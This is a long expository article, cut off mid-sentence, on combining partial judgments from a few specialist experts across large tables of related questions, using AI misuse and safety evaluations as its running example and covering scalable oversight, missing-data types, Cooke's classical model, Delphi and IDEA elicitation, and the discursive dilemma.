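# Evaluating many related questions with few expert judges who each see only a part

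## The problem and a worked example

Many decisions rest on expert judgment because nobody can measure the thing in question directly. The usual procedure is to put one question, or a short list, to a panel whose members can all answer it, and then combine their answers. This is harder when there are hundreds or thousands of related questions, few people are competent to answer any of them, and each of those people knows only part of the field. Most questions then get one expert answer or none. Statisticians, decision analysts and computer scientists have developed methods for pooling such partial judgments and estimating the missing answers. The problem often arises in safety testing of AI systems, which covers many kinds of harm, because few people understand any one of them well.

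A judge is a person whose answer to a question counts as evidence, and a specialist is a judge competent in only some areas. The question space is the full set of questions that an evaluation should answer. It is usually a table with several dimensions, where each cell is one question.

### Many questions, few judges

The number of questions in an evaluation multiplies with each factor it varies. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests whether language models still obey the higher-ranking of two instructions when they are in different languages. The test combines three settings, two conditions and all 36 ordered pairs of six languages, with 100 items per combination, which makes 21,600 cases in each of three subject domains. A seventh language would add 7,800 cases to each domain.

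The number of items in safety tests multiplies in the same way. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, takes its unsafe prompts from a collection that covers nine risk categories in English and Chinese and applies ten attack strategies to each prompt. With a second collection, of ordinary conversations, the total was more than 200,000 prompts. The evaluators used a random 1% from each of 20 groups, 1,993 prompts in all. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests how AI agents handle biological requests, labels each task by four factors (biosafety level, class of biological agent, type of request, technical field) and presents tasks in two framings.

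Software testers have a partial answer to this growth. A program with two settings of three values each and three settings of two values each has 72 configurations, but nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of values from different settings, as *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) notes. If no failure requires a combination of more than two settings, the nine tests are as good as all 72. That assumption is doubtful for an AI system, which might give dangerous help only for a particular combination of hazard, language and disguise. *TestifAI* (2026) also notes that when researchers have applied such methods to deep learning, they have spread the tests widely without modelling how the factors combine.

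The number of expert judges does not grow with the number of questions. Crowd workers can label images, but *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) argues that they cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically sound, and hiring more of them does not supply the missing knowledge. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) adds that even a highly credentialed professional may be of little use, because the job also takes familiarity with how AI systems fail and some skill in designing tests. It claims that this shortage is permanent, but supports the claim with argument rather than a count of available experts.

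Evaluators already work around the shortage of experts. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with human pathogens, has a human baseline from expert biologists who each answered only questions from their own field. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 61% for the AI model Beam and 31% for the human baseline, but cautions that the experts answered these tailored subsets while the model answered every question. Expert attention is also uneven across fields. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chemical risks have received less evaluation than biological ones.

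### Scalable oversight

Oversight of an AI system means people checking what it does and correcting it where necessary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes arrangements in which an operator may watch individual outputs while a domain expert reviews the borderline cases. This works as long as the expert can keep up. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that supervision falls behind when an AI agent acts faster than a person can review or works outside the reviewer's expertise. An evaluation with many questions and few specialists has both problems, because there are more questions than the specialists can review and each specialist is qualified to judge only some of them.

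Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems well with limited human effort, even when the systems are better than their supervisors at the relevant skills. A solution would keep supervision just as good as the systems grow more capable and produce more work.

The emphasis on limited effort goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Its example is a cleaning robot whose user could judge the work after a few hours of inspection but has no time to do that for every training example, and so relies on easily checked signals such as visible dirt. The suggested remedy combines a few time-consuming judgments with many quick ones. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) shifted the emphasis to systems that may outperform people at most of what a task requires. An online essay, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative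 rather than qualitative problem*, argues for returning the emphasis to limited effort. It holds that, in the central case, people could understand any single action of an AI system if they spent long enough on it, but there are too many actions to do this for all of them.

Research on the problem has mostly looked for ways to let non-experts and AI systems do more of the checking. In the experimental design of Bowman and colleagues, non-experts try to get reliable work out of an AI model, and experts take part only at the end of each round, when they grade the result. In their own trial, two groups of five people each worked through 100 questions, and existing answer keys took the place of the experts. Many safety questions have no answer key, and if no expert covers the whole task either, the final check is incomplete. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers splitting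 a hard task into parts that people can check, and finds it unclear whether current proposals of this sort work for loosely defined research tasks. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. The useful methods for the narrower problem of extending a few experts' answers to a large table come mainly from outside AI safety.

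### An assessment with 240 cells

Suppose assessors want to know how dangerous an AI system would be if misused. They consider 8 hazard areas (such as toxins, viruses and attacks on power grids), 6 kinds of help (such as finding materials or troubleshooting a failed attempt) and 5 ways of asking (such as a plain question, a request framed as fiction or a claim to professional need). Each combination is a cell, so there are 8 × 6 × 5 = 240 cells, 30 in each hazard area. One cell, for example, is troubleshooting a virus culture for someone who claims to be a laboratory technician. For each cell, a judge has to decide whether the system's reply would be of real help to someone who meant harm.

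Six specialists are available, each competent in two hazard areas. Four of the areas have two competent specialists and the other four have one. Each specialist has time for 20 answers, so the assessors get 120 answers in total. If each answer goes to a different cell, coverage (the share of cells that at least one competent judge has answered) is 50%.

### Three things the assessors might want

How useful 120 answers are depends on their purpose. If the assessors want an average, such as the share of cells in which the system gives real help, a random sample works well, and they don't need to know about any particular unanswered cell. If the true share is 20%, the judges make no mistakes and the answered cells are a random half of the table, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

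They may instead want an answer for each cell, for example to decide which requests the system should refuse. The average is nearly useless for this. From a share of 20%, they can work out that 48 cells are dangerous but not which ones, and half the table is still blank.

A third aim is to estimate the probability that several events all happen. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biological tasks, recommends matching tasks to the steps of a pathway to harm, so that the results together indicate whether a model could complete the pathway. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of success at each of three steps. Its chance of completing all three is 12.5% if the steps are independent, 50% if one underlying skill decides them all, and zero if success at one step always means failure at another. More answers about single steps, however accurate, do not narrow this range, so the assessors need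 evidence about how success at one step relates to success at the others.

### Links between questions

To learn anything about a blank cell, the assessors must connect it to cells with answers. The connection can be logical, probabilistic or statistical.

A logical link follows from what the questions mean. For example, if the system helps with both finding materials (A) and troubleshooting (B), then it helps with finding materials, so the probability of A-and-B can never exceed that of A. Logical links take no expert time and are never wrong, but they usually rule out only a few answers and seldom settle on one.

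In a probabilistic link, one event makes another more likely. For example, a system that troubleshoots a virus culture for a self-described technician will probably do it for a self-described student too. Someone has to estimate how much more likely the first event makes the second, and that estimate may be wrong.

A statistical link is a regularity across the whole table in which similar questions get similar ratings, whatever the cause. A program can estimate it from the answers, for instance by assuming that the table has low rank (that a few hidden factors per row and per column are enough to reconstruct it). The estimate needs many answers, and it goes wrong for a cell that differs from its neighbours, which may be the cell that matters in a safety assessment.

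### Scoring rules and Bayesian networks

Judges often answer with probabilities, and the assessors need some reason to trust them. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a judge expects to earn most by reporting true beliefs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. Brier's rule deducts a penalty of (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A judge who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected penalty to 0.25.

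The guarantee holds for a judge who cares only about the expected payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that under a quadratic rule like Brier's, a risk-averse judge may prefer a safer, less truthful report. It also notes that a rule can reward honesty and still pay too little to make the research behind a good answer worthwhile. Any such rule also needs an outcome to score against, and many of the 240 cells will never have one.

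A Bayesian network is a compact description of a joint distribution that records which variables depend directly on which. For example, the system's knowledge of virology affects whether it can help the technician and whether it can help the student, but given that knowledge, the two cells may be independent. A joint distribution over 240 yes-or-no cells has 2²⁴⁰ − 1 free probabilities, a 73-digit number. If no cell depends directly on more than two others, a network needs at most 960. The network's structure is a directed acyclic graph, in which arrows connect the variables and never lead back to their start. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* that such a graph encodes independences that every compatible distribution must obey, so leaving out an arrow is a substantive claim. A betting market could in principle supply the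 probabilities, but with only six specialists, there would often be nobody to take the other side of a bet.

### Why a cell is blank

What the assessors can infer from the answered cells depends on why the others are empty. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025) describes the three standard kinds of missing data. Data are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to any of the values, seen or unseen, as when the assessors draw 120 of the 240 cells by lottery. The answered cells are then a fair sample of the table. Such a lottery is rarely possible when each specialist is competent to judge only some of the cells.

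Data are confusingly called "missing at random" if the gaps may depend on what the assessors have observed but, once that is accounted for, do not depend on the unseen answers. Suppose that each specialist divides 20 answers equally between two areas. An area with two specialists then gets answers for 20 of its 30 cells, and an area with one gets answers for 10. If the system gives real help in 10% of cells in the better-staffed areas and 30% of cells elsewhere, the true average is 20%, but a plain average of the answers is about 16.7%. Weighting every area equally removes the error, provided that the cells answered within each area were chosen at random.

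Data are missing not at random if, even after such allowances, whether an answer is missing depends on the answer itself. The review's example is a survey in which overweight people are more likely to withhold their weight. In the assessment, a specialist might skip the replies that look most dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers and testers sometimes entirely withhold chemical and biological results because they are sensitive. If the sensitive results are also the worrying ones, reweighting the published results cannot recover them.

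Mathur and colleagues stress that it is hard in practice to judge whether data are missing at random, because the condition concerns abstract statistical independences, while researchers think about causes, such as why a participant dropped out. Assessors who hand out the questions themselves can give each specialist a random selection of cells from that specialist's own areas, much as survey designers give each respondent a random part of a long questionnaire. The unassigned cells are then missing at random by design, as long as the specialists answer everything they receive.

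### Coverage against overlap

If each cell has only one judge, the assessors can't tell why one specialist finds real help in half the cells and another finds it in a tenth. The hazard areas may differ, or the second specialist may be harder to alarm. To separate these explanations, the assessors need overlap, meaning cells that more than one judge answers.

Overlap lets the assessors measure how well the judges agree. One common measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Goldfarb and colleagues report 0.72 for experts who rated the neutrality of AI answers about the news. Shared cases can also show that one rater scores higher than another, even when both rank the cases similarly. In *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three experts scored AI outputs in a chemical and biological test and agreed closely (0.91 and 0.85 on two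 scales, where 1 is perfect agreement). An AI model used as an automated rater ranked the outputs in roughly the same order as the experts but scored them 24 and 18 points higher out of 100.

In this example, each second opinion uses an answer that could have gone to a blank cell, so every cell with two judges reduces coverage by one cell. If 30 cells get two judges each, they use 60 answers. The other 60 answers go to 60 further cells, which brings the total to 90 cells, or 37.5% of the table.

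| | Areas with two specialists | Areas with one specialist | Whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Answers, if each specialist divides them equally | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Cells covered, one judge each | 80 | 40 | 120 (50%) |
| Cells covered, 30 of them by two judges | 50 | 40 | 90 (37.5%) |

The assessors can place overlap only in the four areas with two specialists, so no second competent opinion exists for the other half of the table. Shared cells also cannot bring all six judges onto one scale, because connecting six people through pairwise comparisons takes at least five links and the four shared areas supply at most four.

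How much the judges' answers should overlap depends on the aim. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) treat a score as the sum of a model's quality, the item's difficulty and random noise. They prove that evaluators estimating an average should never repeat an item, because two scores for one item share its difficulty and so carry partly the same information. They also prove that evaluators comparing two models should use the same items for both, because the shared difficulty then cancels. The same algebra applies to comparing two judges. If difficulty and noise vary equally, a plain average of 120 answers in which 30 cells are answered twice is only as precise as an average of 96 answers to separate cells. Under the same assumption, the estimated difference between two judges with ten answers each has half the variance if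 they answer the same ten cells rather than twenty different ones.

In experiments on labelling, spreading labels evenly across items has mostly worked better than concentrating them on some. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) studied panels of three to five people who labelled emotions in dialogue. On one collection, the first additional label for an item reduced prediction error by 0.583 units and the next by 0.221. In all 15 comparisons in a separate simulation, spreading a fixed budget of labels evenly did better than concentrating it, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant. Labelling emotions is quite different from assessing hazards, and the paper does not present the result as a general law.

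The exception is *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which found that comparisons between two models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 responses to each. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), tracking individual raters' habits raised the best number of raters per item for one dataset from 40 to 100. Both studies concern tasks with large pools of raters, where the spread of opinion is part of what evaluators want to measure. An assessment with at most two competent people per area cannot collect that many responses per item, even if the findings apply to it.

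With more time, the six specialists could fill in more of the table, but some uncertainty would remain because there are only six of them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) derives a bound on the error of models that learn people's preferences from their ratings. With a fixed number of raters, the bound levels off above zero no matter how many answers each rater gives.

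## Questioning a small panel of experts

Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for getting usable numbers, with stated uncertainty, from a few knowledgeable people, whom elicitation researchers call experts. It is common where data are scarce or the question concerns the future. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, lists sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, volcanic hazards and the reliability of new engineering systems among its uses. A procedure sets in advance how the experts answer, whether they see each other's answers and how those answers are combined. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* explains that the group can reach a shared judgment through discussion, or an analyst can apply a formula.

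The obvious way to combine the experts' answers is to average them. The classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues developed from the late 1980s, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on a test.

### Cooke's classical model

The test consists of seed questions from the experts' own field, to which the analyst knows the answers but the experts do not. For instance, *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used seed questions about past changes in food prices and target questions about future ones.

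For every question, each expert gives three values. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer lies below the lowest value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, to which the expert has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

The calibration score measures how well the true answers to the seed questions match those proportions. If there are N seed questions, s_k is the share of true answers that fell into bin k and p_k is the share that should have, the analyst computes

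T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k),

where an empty bin adds nothing. T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck, which the analyst looks up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 is excellent. A score near 0 means that bad luck is a poor excuse.

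An expert could do well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each seed question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains the true answer and every expert's values, and extends it by 10% at each end. If r_k is the share of this range that lies in an expert's bin k, the expert's score for the question is Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k). The analyst then averages these scores over the seed questions. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores 0. An expert whose three values fall 30%, 50% and 70% of the way along the range scores 0.1 × ln(0.05/0.3) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.2), or about 0.55.

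An expert whose calibration score reaches a cutoff gets a weight proportional to calibration times information, and an expert below the cutoff gets no weight. To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries different values. For each value, the analyst combines the experts who pass and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were one more expert. The analyst keeps the cutoff that gives the highest product of calibration and information. The answer to a target question is then the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

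### A panel of three

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin, lowest to highest | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1, 4, 3, 2 | 2, 3, 2, 3 |
| T | 1.50 | 3.56 | 10.62 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.014 |
| Information score (assumed) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Product | 0.137 | 0.188 | 0.025 |
| Weight with no cutoff | 39% | 54% | 7% |
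| Weight if the cutoff excludes C | 42% | 58% | 0% |

Expert C gave narrow ranges, and half of the true answers fell outside them. C's information score is three times B's, but C's calibration score is 22 times lower. In this model, calibration scores often differ by orders of magnitude within a panel, while information scores differ by small factors, so calibration mostly determines which experts get substantial weight. Among reasonably calibrated experts, information can still determine who gets more weight, which is why B outweighs A.

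With three experts, the analyst has only three combinations to compare: A, B and C together, A with B, and A alone. Suppose A with B scores best, and A, B and C give probabilities of 30%, 10% and 60% that a harmful quantity exceeds a threshold. The weighted average of A and B is then about 18%, while a plain average of all three would be 33%.

### Do performance weights work?

The largest body of evidence comes from studies that organisations commissioned for real decisions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) analysed 33 of them, conducted between 2006 and March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Testing the experts was worthwhile, since Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

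When Colson and Cooke scored the combinations on the same seed questions used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. This is weak evidence, because the analyst had chosen the cutoff to do well on those questions. A fairer test would use the target questions, but their answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with 80% of each study's seed questions, scored the result on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies, which would have a probability of about 0.001 if the two methods were equally good. The typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to 1.4.

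Performance weighting's remaining advantage came from narrower answers. On the held-back questions, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. Assessors who fear a falsely narrow range more than a wide one could reasonably prefer equal weights. In the San Diego study, performance weighting scored 0.61 against 0.36 for equal weighting on the original seed questions, but less than half as well as equal weighting on the held-back ones. The calibration of the best expert predicted how well the method would do, with a correlation of 0.50, so the method depends on having a good expert on the panel. The size of the panel and the number of seed questions did not predict its performance.

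Robert Clemen was the first to ask how well the model does on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the rest. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng later applied the same test to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

Cooke replied that the test is biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the record has equal numbers of heads and tails. If experts are weighted by how well they predicted the record, these two get equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. Remove one tail and the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head instead gives the missing head the same 32%. The example is less decisive than it looks, because it assumes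 an exactly even record. If the tosses are independent, the missing one does not tend to contradict the rest on average, and part of the poor score reflects unstable weights. This instability is a problem with so few seed questions, because removing one can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early comparisons scored the model by its own formula, calibration times information, and on the same questions that had set the weights. Holding back questions addresses the second problem. On the first, Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis of 62 studies, which tried every split of the seed questions. The performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. This measure does not come from the model, but the number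 of predictions overstates the evidence because they reuse the same 62 studies many times.

Other critics point out that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so an expert might score better by misreporting what they believe. The reply is that the combined score with a cutoff rewards honesty as the number of seed questions grows. Cooke also rejects the usual alternative, which is to add up a proper score, such as Brier's, over the questions. An expert who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads would get the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads is strong evidence that the expert was wrong. Both points have merit, but the first relies on having many seed questions, and ten is too few.

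### Linked seed questions

Calleo's newer objection is that the calibration score assumes independent seed questions, but analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years. One surprise, such as an unusually bad harvest, can then push many true answers in the same direction and make a good expert look incompetent. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although conclusions about individual experts depended on how Calleo modelled the correlation between questions. If the underlying correlation between any two questions is at least 0.25, adding more of them never provides more information than about 15 independent questions would.

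This can change the weights a great deal. If the ten seed questions in the three-expert example carry only as much information as five independent ones, Calleo's simplest correction halves each T, which raises C's calibration score from 0.014 to 0.15. With no cutoff, C's weight rises from 7% to 33%.

For the assessors with 240 cells and six specialists, ten seed questions per specialist would use up half of the panel's 120 answers, unless the specialists could find more time. A specialist in toxins and a specialist in power grids would also need different seed questions, so a difference between their scores might only mean that one set was harder. And few questions about whether a reply would help an attacker have a known answer. Where seed questions are unavailable, analysts can weight judges by how coherent their answers are.

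The closest real case is a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, which spread 72 experts over 134 panels. Colson and Cooke left it out of their analysis because its panels overlapped too much to treat as independent. The validation evidence therefore comes from panels in which nearly all members answered every question.

### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The other main procedures need no seed questions. They are meant to improve the answers by letting experts learn from each other, while limiting the influence of high-ranking or outspoken experts.

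Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. Experts answer separately and give reasons, see a summary of what the others wrote, and answer again. After two or more rounds, the analyst combines the final answers.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three such rounds with 272 experts, who assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. Each expert rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so the study had to combine partial judgments, though it had far more people than most. The experts also rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk on a five-point scale, and the study counted a consensus where 90% of ratings were within one point of the median. They reached consensus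 on 81% of the group-risk pairs with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and on 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The consensus rule cannot explain this gap, because it is stricter at the top of the scale, where only two ratings count as agreement, than in the middle, where three do.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a discussion among the experts. They first study the question and answer privately. They then discuss the anonymous answers, mainly to share evidence and clear up differences over what the words mean, and answer privately again. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* notes that the protocol does not seek agreement, so that peer pressure does not distort individual judgments. It also reports that the protocol has done well against prediction markets in early studies.

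Ecologists have used IDEA on a table much like the one with 240 cells. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, experts estimated how well groups of African species survive under nine kinds of land use. A full set of answers was 54 cells for primate experts, who had six groups, and 297 cells for plant experts, who had 33. Experts could skip whatever they did not know, so the blank cells may not be missing at random.

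In SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, the experts also start with private judgments, then discuss why these differ. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* describes how the group here works towards a consensus. A facilitator asks the experts to agree on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after hearing them all. The result comes with reasons and doesn't require weighting the experts, but it depends heavily on the facilitator, and one persuasive person can shift it.

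The formula used to combine the experts' answers also affects the result. IDEA recommends averaging their low, best and high values separately. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* defends this method as simple but notes mixed evidence on how well it works. If one expert's range is 0 to 10 and another's is 90 to 100, the method gives 45 to 55, a range that neither expert believes. Averaging the experts' probability distributions instead keeps probability in both ranges. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, the averaged values were so overconfident that they failed a calibration test at the 5% level, while equally weighted averages of the distributions failed it in one.

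### Eliciting dependence

All these procedures handle one question at a time. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if nobody takes extra precautions. If there were 18 risks of exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

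To find out, an analyst has to ask conditional questions, such as how likely one event is if another has happened. The number of such questions grows quickly. In a Bayesian network, a yes/no variable with five yes/no parents needs 2⁵ = 32 probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' values. That single variable requires more than the 20 answers each specialist in the example has time to give.

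Noisy-OR is a common shortcut. Suppose the variable is whether an untrained person completes a laboratory step, and the five parents are possible aids: an AI system, a written protocol, a skilled colleague, a commercial kit and earlier practice. The expert gives one number for each aid, the probability q that it would be enough by itself. The person fails only if every available aid fails, so

P(success) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…,

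with one factor for each aid that is present. If the AI system is enough with probability 0.3 and the protocol with probability 0.5, having both gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A sixth number, the leak, covers success with none of the listed aids. With a leak of 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.69. Five or six answers thus replace 32.

The shortcut assumes that each aid can work alone and that whether one works is independent of whether another does. It fails badly when aids work only in combination. If the protocol and the kit are each useless without the other, both get a probability of zero, and the formula gives zero for the pair even if together they nearly always succeed. When aids overlap, the formula's estimate is too high. If the AI system only repeats the protocol, the probability of success with both is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.65. The formula also cannot represent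 a harmful aid, such as confident bad advice, because adding an aid never lowers the result.

For misuse of AI, the failure with combinations is more dangerous because it hides a risk. As a partial safeguard, the analyst can ask the expert directly about one or two combinations, such as all five aids together, and compare the answers with the formula's results. If they differ, the analyst can fill in more of the table or use a different shortcut, such as noisy-AND, which suits aids that are all necessary.

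The way experts answer may also make their estimates dependent on each other. The IDEA primer warns that an expert who estimates outcomes for both a treatment and a control group will probably anchor one estimate on the other. It advises analysts to model the two as linked.

### Elicited models of AI risk

Since 2025, several groups have used these procedures to turn AI test results into estimates of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports a small pilot that used the IDEA protocol. The researchers asked how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with help from an AI system, given the hardest task the system could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Without AI, the probability was 25%. The question had five versions, each about a harder task than the last. Of the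 20 people invited, seven answered, and the researchers excluded two of these for misreading the question.

The experts worked in two groups. For the easiest task, their final answers were all between 25% and 30%. For the hardest, three people in one group said 70%, 70% and 75%, and two in the other both said 38%, so the mean of 58% was not close to anyone's answer. One group thought that solving such tasks would be a big advantage to criminals with limited skills, while the other thought that tidy exercises reveal little about messy real attacks. The groups had talked separately after every task, and with only two small groups, we can't tell whether the split came from those discussions or from who happened to be in each group.

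*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a later and larger project by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing to espionage by states. Each model is a Bayesian network that combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts made estimates for only one model, ransomware attacks on small firms. It had ten uncertain factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert made 50 estimates and then revised them in a second round. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a confidence that the truth lay between them, so each expert gave 200 numbers per round. The researchers report that such a process takes weeks or months.

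The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Experts should give wider ranges when their estimates are further from the group's average, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the starting value for an attack without AI, and another gave the same answer at every level of capability. In a panel this small, such slips can noticeably change the result.

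For the other eight models, an AI model played five fictional experts. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times as large as the AI's. The researchers advise against using the numbers for decisions yet.

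The models' simple treatment of dependence also has drawbacks. The experts estimated the chance of success at each step of an attack given success at the previous step, and the researchers multiplied these estimates. The product is right if success at one step implies success at all earlier ones, or if the earlier steps add no further information. When an attacker needs only one of two techniques to work, the researchers treated the techniques as independent given the AI's capability. Two techniques with a 40% chance each then give a 64% chance of success, but if the same defence stops both, the true figure could be as low as 40%. The networks also cannot give the probability of success at one step given success at any other. Linking each factor to two test scores instead of one would help capture more of what an AI system can do, but with five levels per test, each expert would have to make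 250 estimates instead of 50.

Researchers have applied similar methods to biological risks. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a six-parameter model to divide an attack into stages. Its evidence includes past cases, a forecasting survey and expert interviews.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) put conditional questions to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and a 1.5% chance if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The study included thirteen scenarios about AI capabilities, but covering every combination of thirteen yes/no capabilities would take 8,192 questions.

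Most participants expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so when the researchers tested it in April 2025. The experts' overall estimate of 0.3% therefore rested partly on a mistaken view of what AI could do, though this does not show that the conditional estimate of 1.5% was wrong.

Forecasts in this field have also been tested directly against the result of a randomised trial, which measured how much AI helps people with laboratory work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, generalists with strong forecasting records predicted the result better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After the participants saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts, their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 fell within a much narrower range.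 It is still unknown whether the narrower range is more accurate.

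## Dividing one question among specialists

The procedures for small panels put whole questions to people who can answer them, but for some questions the panel has no such person. For example, whether an AI system's reply would help someone release a toxin may depend on both chemistry and medicine, and the panel may have nobody who knows enough about both. The assessors can still ask each specialist about one part, but they then need a rule for combining the answers, and errors in the parts add up.

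### The discursive dilemma

Combining yes-or-no answers is difficult even when every judge can assess every part. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, illustrate this with a case from legal theory. A court should hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The three judges disagree:

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
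|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it and that the defendant is not liable. This inconsistency is called the discursive dilemma. It arises because a different pair of judges supports each premise, and only judge 3 supports both. With three premises, a majority can accept every premise while all the judges reject the conclusion.

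If the court uses a premise-based procedure, the judges vote on each premise and the verdict follows from the results, so the defendant is liable. If it uses a conclusion-based procedure, each judge reaches a verdict and the court counts those verdicts, so the defendant is not liable.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a group must judge two separate claims, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction. No rule for combining the judges' verdicts can always reach a verdict on every claim, avoid contradiction and accept whatever follows from the accepted claims, while also meeting three conditions. The rule must work for every combination of rational individual judgments (universal domain), give all judges equal influence (anonymity), and make the group's verdict on each claim depend only on the judges' verdicts on that claim, in the same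 way for every claim (systematicity).

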